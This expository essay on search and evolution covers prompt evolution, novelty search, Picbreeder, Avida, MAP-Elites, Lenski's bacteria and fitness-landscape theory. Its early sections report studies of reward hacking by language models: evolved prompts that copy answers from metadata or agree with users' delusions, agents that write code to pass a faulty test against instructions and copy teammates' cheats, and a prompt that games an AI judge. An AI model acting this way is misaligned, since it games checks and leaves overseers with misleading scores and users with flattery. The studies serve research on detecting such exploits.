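An agent that queries a validation set many times could in principle tune its model to those particular examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between validation scores and performance on new data stays small in ordinary research. The proposed explanation, given in the title, is that a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a sample. This would favour a compact program over a long one with the same validation score.

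### Exploits written in plain language

Evolution can also work on the instructions given to a language model. The GEPA method keeps a pool of prompts. It runs a model with one of them on a batch of tasks, shows the answers and rewards to a second model, and asks that model for a better prompt. If the new prompt gets a higher reward on the same batch, it joins the pool. GEPA chooses which prompts to revise from those that do best on at least one task, so a single early success can't dominate the pool.

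In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. They built exploits into three tasks. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and models were rewarded for following it. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, a model had to criticise its own solution to a word puzzle, but a grader might mark the solution down if it did.

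The best evolved prompts for the first task earned rewards of 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.38 to 0.40 when the researchers scored them on correct answers instead. Each prompt included its exploit explicitly. One contained instructions to look for an answer field in the question's metadata, copy the letter in it if the field was there, and otherwise solve the problem.

An AI monitor that read the prompts recognised exploits more often than one that read the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. The prompts were also easy to repair. Deleting the offending instructions reduced the exploits and improved the true score, though it lowered the reward. Reinforcement learning reached higher rewards than prompts in two of the three tasks, but it needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls, and it changes the model's weights, which contain no instructions to delete.

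These experiments don't show how often prompt evolution finds exploits by itself. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the second model to look for exploits, because the models they used seemed to avoid suggesting them. Random mutation doesn't avoid exploits in this way. All the exploits were also simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning.

Prompt evolution can find an exploit in an ordinary scorer. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a case from practice in which one language model explained defects and another judged the explanations. A prompt change raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

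A search that changes only a short prompt, not billions of weights, can still exploit a flawed scorer. Wahi tests this in a small mathematical model with five possible outputs and a starting true average reward of 0.31. When the scorer overrates rare outputs, a prompt-like method with limited reach ends at a true reward of 0.60, while choosing the best-scoring of thousands of samples ends near 0.10. When the scorer overrates the most common output, the prompt-like method falls to 0.04. Limited reach protects against exploits that are hard to reach, but not against one that is already close by. The numbers are invented, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how typical they are.

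### Cheating by example

In the scheduling runs, an exploit spread because the search copied high-scoring programs. Language-model agents can also pick up an exploit by reading someone else's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could pass that test only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade.

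When agents worked alone, 7% cheated in this way. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate code. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the cheat instead of pasting the code.

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents with an empty file, 30 cheated when the instructions included that sentence. When it was removed, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

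Vaid's agents copied cheats even when those cheats had been rejected. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the file. Under selection alone, an exploit dies out when the scorer rejects the design that uses it, because that design leaves no descendants. But if the rejected design stays visible, agents can still learn the method from it. This could matter for systems like AlphaEvolve, which put earlier programs into the model's prompt as inspiration. Correcting an exploit's score would remove its advantage as a parent, but the model could still copy it from the prompt. Vaid's agents did not evolve, so nobody has yet shown this effect in a system like AlphaEvolve.

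Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But cheating did not spread on a second problem in the same networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

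Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Other models cheated less when honest agents warned them. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. But once the file had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task contained a test that honest work could not pass, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

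## Why can rewarding progress towards a goal prevent reaching it?

A search can fail even when the scorer has no loophole to exploit. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the exit of a maze and is scored on how close it is to the exit when time runs out. One corridor heads straight for the exit but ends at a wall 2 metres short. The only route to the exit starts in the opposite direction and takes the robot 14 metres away before turning back. A controller that gets halfway along this route finishes 14 metres from the exit, so selection discards it and keeps one that drives into the dead end and finishes 2 metres away. This happens even if two more mutations would have taken the discarded controller to the exit.

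This is deception, where steps that raise the score lead away from the best designs. The dead end is a local optimum because any small change to a controller that takes the robot there leaves it further from the exit. Deception differs from an exploit, such as the brake programs that got perfect scores for terrible braking by overflowing the simulator's number format. The robot in the dead end really is 2 metres from the exit, and a robot that got out would score best. The score correctly measures how far from the exit each robot ends up, but not how many changes separate its controller from a successful one, so measuring the distance more accurately would produce the same ranking and the same failure.

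Lehman and Stanley compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. The wearer gets free by pushing their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

### Searching for anything new

Their remedy, novelty search, removes the distance to the exit from selection altogether. A design's score is instead its average distance from the most similar behaviours so far:

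ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the behaviour of the new design, and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past designs. The experimenter chooses k, what counts as behaviour, and how to measure the difference between behaviours, dist. A design whose ρ exceeds a set threshold joins the archive, which discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already explored.

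In the maze, a robot's behaviour is where it ends up. Suppose k is 3 and dist is straight-line distance. A robot in the crowded dead end might have neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, so its novelty is 0.2. A robot halfway along the real route, where few others have been, might have neighbours 3, 4 and 5 metres away, so its novelty is 4 and it becomes a parent. As more robots reach that spot, its novelty falls and the search starts to favour robots that end up elsewhere.

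Lehman and Stanley tested this by evolving small neural networks to control robots. They used NEAT, a method that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Within each comparison, only the selection score differed. The tests used two mazes and a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. In the harder maze, robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores.

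| Result | Selection by progress | Selection by novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average trials needed | 56,334 | 18,274 | not given |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 2.88 m | 4.04 m | not run |
| Walking, best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m | not run |

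On the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes for it instead of 3, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Rewarding distance can keep evolution from finding a walking gait. Early attempts to swing the legs usually make the robot fall at once, so a controller that just lunges forward scores higher. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling as much as new ways of walking. Once it has found the limited number of ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Novelty search produced a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs.

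Novelty search does not have to try every possible controller, because it counts all the networks that drive a robot into the same corner as one behaviour. NEAT also gives the search some order by starting with simple networks, which tend to produce simple behaviours. The best walkers from novelty search also had smaller networks, with 88 connections on average, compared with 273 for those selected on distance.

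### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by eye, is a less artificial example. Each picture comes from a small network that computes every pixel's shade from its position. Visitors chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and could continue from pictures others had published. They bred recognisable butterflies, cars and faces without any common target. A famous picture of a skull descends from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

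Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six of these pictures into targets. They used Picbreeder's evolutionary method and kind of network, but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for how closely each picture matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures per run.

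| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the original | Runs that matched it | Average connections in the matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | – |

The line that led to the Skull involved 1,110 pictures (74 × 15), while each failed run examined up to 4.5 million. The method can produce the Skull, since it did so once. The matching score was also useful when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the simple pattern and left only its five weights to evolve. In that test, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

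The researchers attribute the failures to the intermediate steps evolution has to pass through. For about the first seven generations, the ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so selecting for resemblance eliminates them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would eliminate them more reliably. Even the successful runs matched the target one patch at a time, adding a little structure for each patch, which is why their networks were so large.

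The comparison is uneven because the 1,110 pictures include only the line that happened to produce a skull, and leave out all the lines in which visitors bred something else. Nobody on Picbreeder had to find that particular skull, and Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that evolving it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. They reply that the site's real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures, not any single one. That is a fair description of Picbreeder, but it doesn't help a designer who needs one particular thing. Still, the experiment shows that resemblance to the finished product can be a very poor guide to choosing parents.

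Picbreeder's results also depended heavily on its visitors' taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and Risi, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, chose the parents. The models found novel images, but their output differed clearly from what people had bred, so removing the target is not enough to reproduce the original results.

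### A logic function built from simpler ones

Researchers can trace every step in the evolution of a complex ability in Avida, a digital world where programs copy themselves and earn computer time for useful work. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) followed the evolution of a function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. For example, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. Avida's programs have only one built-in logic instruction, nand, and EQU takes at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

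Each function an organism performed multiplied its computing speed, by factors ranging from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. Each population held 3,600 organisms, all descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but not perform any logic functions.

- **All nine functions rewarded.** EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.
- **One or two of the simpler functions unrewarded.** EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under each of the 36 combinations the researchers tried.
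- **Only EQU rewarded.** EQU evolved in none of 50 populations, although these tested more variants on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million.

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of them was rewarded. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first organism with EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

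The last of these experiments failed because a reward for EQU alone gives no credit for partial progress, so it favours no direction, whereas the reward in the maze favoured a wrong one. Adding rewards for simpler functions as further objectives solved this problem, much as AlphaEvolve's graded score for overlapping spheres did.

Even with all the rewards in place, the closely studied population took 111 steps to reach EQU, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The 110th step destroyed the NAND function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The 111th produced EQU but destroyed the AND function. When the researchers reversed the 110th mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on that harmful change. If copying efficiency stayed the same, losing NAND divided the organism's speed by 2, losing AND divided it by 4 and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32,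 so the two steps together made the organism four times as fast.

Only two organisms ever had the damaged genome. A rule that kept only the fittest would have removed both, but in Avida a slow organism can still leave offspring before another one replaces it. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, three depended in this way on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* showed that strong selection can lose good designs to noise, and in Avida it could lose them even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

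*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) prevented harmful mutations in some digital populations to test whether detours through lower fitness affect how far a population gets. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the restricted populations could not reach.

### The best design of every kind

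*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which keeps the score but limits which designs compete with one another. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses some features of behaviour, such as how high a walking robot holds its body and how often its feet touch the ground. Dividing each feature into bands gives a grid of cells.
2. The program runs some random designs. It places each one in the cell that matches its behaviour and keeps only the highest scorer in each cell.
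3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the design there.
4. It runs the copy and measures both its behaviour and its score. The copy may belong in a different cell from its parent.
5. If that cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time.

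Suppose one robot lunges 2 metres and falls, while another takes two shaky steps and covers half a metre. An ordinary search keeps the first. In MAP-Elites they occupy different cells, so the stepping robot survives and can have offspring. Researchers call methods like this quality diversity, because they look for many different designs, each good of its kind.

A six-legged robot's elbow-walking gait came from such a grid, with one dimension for the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Dividing each dimension into five bands gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. If the robot breaks a leg, it can also search the filled grid for a replacement gait among designs that already work.

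MAP-Elites also produced the pictures that fooled the classifier AlexNet, using one cell for each class. The grid helps a search avoid some dead ends, but each cell still keeps whichever candidate scores highest, so an exploit can win there as easily as in an ordinary search.

A grid also takes many trials to fill. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, try to reduce the number. The best designs in different cells probably have a lot in common, so their genomes should lie close together even when their behaviours do not. A search can then concentrate on that region of genome space.

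Systems built on language models have borrowed the idea of keeping good designs of different kinds. AlphaEvolve's database of programs draws on MAP-Elites, and GEPA's pool of prompts works similarly. The evidence that this helps is weak so far, since Gupta and colleagues found no rule for choosing parents that reliably beat always editing the best program. One possible reason is that a language model can rewrite half a program in one edit, which lets it escape dead ends that would trap a search using small random mutations. Another is that few of the test problems may be deceptive.

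### How far the case against objectives goes

Lehman and Stanley end their paper with the claim that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them," but their own experiments show some limits of this advice. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel but taught them nothing about getting through a maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for progress succeeded in only 2 of 100, so the failure of novelty search is no argument for going back to the objective. It does mean that the walls had helped novelty search by limiting where robots could go. For tasks without such limits, Lehman and Stanley suggest counting a design's novelty only if it meets some basic requirement.

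The choice of behaviour measure can also reintroduce knowledge of the goal. In a task about reaching a place, the experimenters recorded where each robot finished. When they recorded only its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors could be equally far from the exit and so counted as the same. The measure is a proxy for which differences will matter later, and a poor one can cause novelty search to overlook intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution.

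The measure of behaviour doesn't have to be very precise, though. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one made no significant difference, even though it enormously enlarged the space of possible behaviours. A coarse grid that distinguished only 16 finishing areas made the search about three times slower, but the search still did far better than selection on progress. These results are good evidence that novelty search tolerates a rough measure in a maze, where position obviously matters. They are weaker evidence for problems such as sorting images into classes, where Lehman and Stanley doubt that novelty search would work without added constraints.

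Many tasks also let a search improve its score step by step until it reaches the goal. Both methods solved the medium maze every time, and *Hill Sampling* slightly beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing by repeatedly building on the best program. Novelty search doesn't reward refining a design that already roughly works. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication of the maze experiment in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and progress found more exact ones. Their own search ignores the exit when choosing parents, but the program still checks whether each robot has reached it so that the search can stop.

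The defenders' main reply, made in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its score gives about which way to go. This is plausible, because the early steps towards something very complex are unlikely to resemble it. But the researchers chose the increasingly difficult test problems in the supporting experiments, so the results can't establish how common deception is among the problems people want to solve. The EQU experiment also suggests that designers who know some useful intermediate abilities can reward those, so the argument is strongest where nobody knows them. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". They claim that a search can use many kinds of information besides progress towards the objective.

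### The same picture from different networks

A search can reach its target and still miss something that the score does not measure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the Picbreeder network that draws the Skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it to draw the same picture by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network drew an almost identical skull.

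Woolley and Stanley's evolutionary runs never reached the Skull, but a different search with the same target did, so whether a target is deceptive depends on how the search moves as well as on the score. The layout of the wiring matters too, because gradient descent also failed when Kumar and colleagues applied it to the original, irregular wiring.

The two networks are very different inside. Each neuron's response across the picture can be drawn as a picture of its own. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetrical early on, and only 24 of them are distinct. In the trained network, they form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or close one eye, while any such change in the trained network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's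 structure unified and factored, and the trained network's structure fractured and entangled. They compare the trained network to messy software that contains several slightly different copies of the same logic.

This difference determines what the design can evolve into. A single mutation can give the skull a wider mouth in the first network, but not in the second. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had already studied this quality in Picbreeder's networks in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017). One of their examples is an apple whose size and stem can vary separately.

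Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters most. The Skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, so every later feature built on that symmetry. Training towards the finished picture didn't favour learning symmetry first. But the two histories also differ in other ways. People who liked symmetry chose the parents in Picbreeder, and its networks started small and grew, so the comparison can't show that having a target caused the disorder. Kumar and colleagues call their paper a position paper about a toy problem, and say that other kinds of gradient descent might avoid the effect.

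Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models have the same fault. In their example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate methods for the two. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They point out that GPT-4 may have a tidier internal structure or may simply have seen more examples in training, and correct answers alone can't show which.

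Two later papers test whether training towards a target can produce the orderly kind of network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its internal pictures became clearer and more symmetrical. They measured order as the share of weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. Scores also depended on the number of layers, peaking at a depth that differed from picture to picture. So gradient descent can find some of this structure, but only in a narrow range of designs.

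Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose authors include both Lehman and Stanley, changed the score instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's internal patterns, and added a penalty for patterns that it could not reconstruct well:

total error = error on the task + λ × reconstruction error

The weight λ starts at zero and rises, so the first network can begin to learn its task before the penalty takes effect. With this penalty, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns, while its picture stayed nearly the same.

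They also tried the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. A network on this task often memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the penalty, it typically learned to solve new ones in about a twelfth of the training steps, though each step also included work on the second network. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that orderly networks might require an open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues think gradient descent may be able to find such networks with the right penalty. This would mean keeping the target and adding to the score a measure of how the network reaches it.

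## Can improvement continue for ever under one fixed rule?

The longest-running test of this question uses bacteria. On 24 February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve flasks of *Escherichia coli* from two nearly identical strains. The daily routine has hardly changed since, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026). Someone moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold and use up the glucose. This takes roughly 6.6 generations a day, so a full year adds more than 2,000. The project's website, The Long-Term Evolution Experiment (2025), put the total at 82,500 in November 2025.

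Cells that leave more descendants by the next transfer make up more of the next flask, without anyone ranking them. To measure progress, the researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations, revive it later and let it compete with the ancestor in the same broth. A genetic marker makes one side's colonies red and the other's white, so the researchers can count each before and after the competition. Relative fitness, w, is the evolved bacteria's number of doublings divided by the ancestor's. If the evolved bacteria multiply 160-fold (7.3 doublings) while the ancestor multiplies 40-fold (5.3 doublings), w is 1.38.

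### A curve without a ceiling

Fitness rose quickly in the first few thousand generations and then more and more slowly. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski asked whether it was approaching a ceiling. They fitted two formulas to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the results, where t is the number of generations:

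- **With a ceiling (hyperbolic):** w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- **Without a ceiling (power law):** w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The first formula can never exceed 1.7007. The second has no upper limit.

| Generation | With a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Both curves fit the data fairly well, but the power law fits better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

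The 2015 study then tested both formulas on new data. In more than 1,100 competitions, samples from nine of the populations competed against a strain from generation 40,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling. The gain exceeded the power law's prediction by only slightly more than chance would explain. All nine populations improved in both halves of that period.

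Under the power law, fitness has no ceiling, but it rises slowly. Each doubling of the number of generations raises it by about 7%. Fitness would not reach twice its generation-60,000 level until about generation 89 million, or some 37,000 years of daily transfers. In NPR's *Bacterial competition in lab shows evolution never stops* (2013), Lenski said that the ancestor doubles in about an hour and the bacteria of generation 50,000 in about 40 minutes, and he predicted about 20 minutes after a million years. Some bacteria already grow that fast in richer surroundings, so the forecast breaks no known physical limit.

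Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski explained the slowdown with two processes. A beneficial mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of these mutations disappear. A model with both processes produces a power law. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone can hardly distinguish between explanations. Even models in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits can produce such a curve.

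The bacteria's DNA also showed signs of rapid adaptation throughout the experiment. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced all twelve populations every 500 generations and found several beneficial mutations competing at once. In most populations, separate lineages also coexisted for long periods, and each kept evolving.

The most recent reanalysis supports the power law, but by a narrow margin. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) fitted both kinds of curve to the 2013 data without first averaging the populations. The power law explained 70.1% of the variation, and the curve with a ceiling explained 68.2%. The power law also explained more when growth was counted per day instead of per generation, although the two measures often gave different results for which population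 was fittest.

Their power law has a slightly different form, w = 1 + (0.000007t)^0.30. At generation 60,000 it gives 1.77, close to the original 1.72. At a million generations it gives 2.8 instead of 2.25, and at a billion about 15 instead of 4.3. Two curves without a ceiling can therefore nearly match over the whole experiment but give very different predictions for the distant future. The researchers also tested only one kind of curve with a ceiling, and one that levelled off much later could fit as well as either power law. Still, improvement continued well past the point where the simplest curve with a ceiling would have nearly levelled off.

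They come from surroundings that change somewhat, even though the recipe for the broth does not. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five mutations that had spread early in the experiment and that researchers had considered beneficial in all circumstances. How much they helped depended on how common they already were. Each population is therefore part of the environment that tests its mutations, even though the experimenters keep everything else the same.

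The bacteria can still adapt, even though their gains are now slow. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, bacteria spent 1,000 generations in a medium where nitrogen, not glucose, ran out first. Their fitness there rose by 56%, a gain that took at least 20,000 generations in Lenski's flasks. Others spent 1,000 generations in Lenski's usual medium and did not improve significantly.

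### Peaks that nobody can reach

There are only finitely many genomes of a given length, so one of them must have the highest fitness. The same is true of any search over designs of limited size. A population that only moves to fitter genomes must therefore stop improving eventually, and biologists have often assumed that it stops soon.

In a fitness landscape, every possible genome is a point, its fitness is the height there, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation, so a local optimum is a peak. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that the climb to even the nearest peak can take far too many steps to finish. He developed the argument in a 2019 paper, *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*.

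A small example has four switches, each on (1) or off (0), and these invented scores:

| First two switches | Last two: 00 | Last two: 10 | Last two: 01 | Last two: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 01 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The only peak is 0011, with a score of 11. A search starts at 0000, flips one switch at a time, and always takes the flip that raises the score most. It goes

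0000 (1) → 1000 (3) → 1100 (5) → 1110 (6) → 1111 (7) → 0111 (9) → 0011 (11).

The search turns the first two switches on and later turns both off. A two-step route was available through 0010, but its first step gains 1 point, while the first step the search took gains 2. The search never gets stuck and every step is an improvement, but it takes six steps instead of two.

The waste grows quickly as switches are added. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) gives Kaznatcheev's general recipe. If a landscape takes k steps to climb, adding two switches in the right way produces one that takes 2(k + 1) steps, because the search has to make the original climb twice. Four switches take 6 steps, 20 take 2,046, and 100 take about 2 × 10¹⁵. At one step a second, the climb with 100 switches would take around 70 million years.

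Landscapes like this require sign epistasis, which means that a mutation helps when paired with one version of another gene and harms when paired with a different version. In the example, turning on the first switch helps while the last two are off and harms once both are on. Without sign epistasis, every uphill route to the peak takes at most n steps for n switches.

The example is slow only for a search that always takes the biggest gain. A search that picked uphill steps at random would often find the shortcut. Kaznatcheev adapted another construction to slow random search, in which the expected number of steps grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of n, even though a route of fewer than n steps exists from every point. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) calls such single-peaked landscapes semismooth. The search always reaches the best design eventually,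 but it may take too long to be useful.

On harder landscapes, every uphill route from some starting points is exponentially long, so no way of choosing among improving steps gives a short route. These landscapes also require reciprocal sign epistasis, where two mutations each do harm alone but help together, or the reverse. Kaznatcheev found such landscapes in the NK model, a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and that of K others, and K = 2 is enough. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) shows that they exist even when genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions is nearly as simple as a line.

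Kaznatcheev's broadest result also covers larger mutations, sexual reproduction and random drift, but it assumes that no efficient method solves every problem in a class called PLS. These are problems of finding a design that no small change improves, and finding a local peak in the NK model is as hard as any of them. Most computer scientists believe the assumption. If they are right, no efficient evolutionary process of any kind can reach a local peak on every NK landscape.

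These theorems are about the worst case, so they show that endless climbs exist but not how common they are. Kaznatcheev chose the worst case because biologists had no good evidence about what typical landscapes look like. Half of the twelve measurement studies he cites had mapped only four or five genetic positions. He also mentions that antibodies usually stop adapting to an infection after six to eight mutations, though nobody had checked whether they had reached a peak.

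Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) made larger maps in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, measuring how strongly 30,000 DNA sequences regulated a gene for each of three bacterial proteins. All three landscapes had thousands of peaks, most of them low, but small beneficial steps led to the rare high peaks more often than chance. The sequences were short, so the results can't rule out very long climbs across a whole genome. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found in theory that on many landscapes the time to discover a new function grows exponentially with sequence length, even when broad slopes lead towards that function.

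Even if improvement never ends, the gains may become too small to matter. If the scores on a 100-switch landscape ran only from 1 to 2, the average gain per step would be less than one part in a quadrillion. In a real population, chance would outweigh such a small difference. Lenski's bacteria may be on a landscape of this kind, or on one with a peak that they will reach in a few thousand years. The fitness curve so far would look much the same either way.

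### What selection can learn from performance alone

A separate theory concerns which abilities selection can produce in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats an organism as a function r that receives n yes-or-no signals from its surroundings and responds with +1 or −1. Each set of signals x has an ideal response f(x). The organism's performance is the average of r(x) × f(x) over the situations it meets, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that is right half the time scores 0.

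Each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and selection estimates their performance from a limited number of situations. Selection then picks a mutant that is clearly better than the parent or, if there is none, one that is about as good. A class of functions is evolvable if some way of making mutants gets close to any target in the class in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

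Selection in this model depends only on average performance, not on which responses were wrong. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains that anything evolvable can therefore also be learned through statistical queries. In this restricted form of learning, the learner can estimate properties of the examples but not see the examples themselves (Feldman, 2010, *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*).

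Valiant showed that simple rules such as "respond only if signals 2, 5 and 9 are all present" can evolve if every combination of signals is equally likely, but parity functions can't. A parity function depends on whether the number of active signals in some chosen group is odd or even. With 20 signals there are about a million possible groups. An organism that uses the wrong group, even one that differs by a single signal, is right exactly half the time and scores 0. Every wrong group gets this same score, so selection can't favour those closer to the right one.

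In 2009, Valiant asked whether rules of intermediate difficulty called monotone DNF formulas could evolve. An example is "respond if signals 1 and 4 are present, or if 2, 3 and 7 are". The question stayed open until *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla, 2026) proved that these rules are not evolvable when all combinations of signals are equally likely. Even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot get within 1% error using a polynomial number of queries of polynomial accuracy, so the difficulty comes from how little information average performance contains.

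The limits also depend on how the score measures performance. Feldman showed that a much larger class of functions becomes evolvable if the organism can give graded responses and selection penalises the square of each error. Some of his evolutionary procedures improve steadily without ever losing performance.

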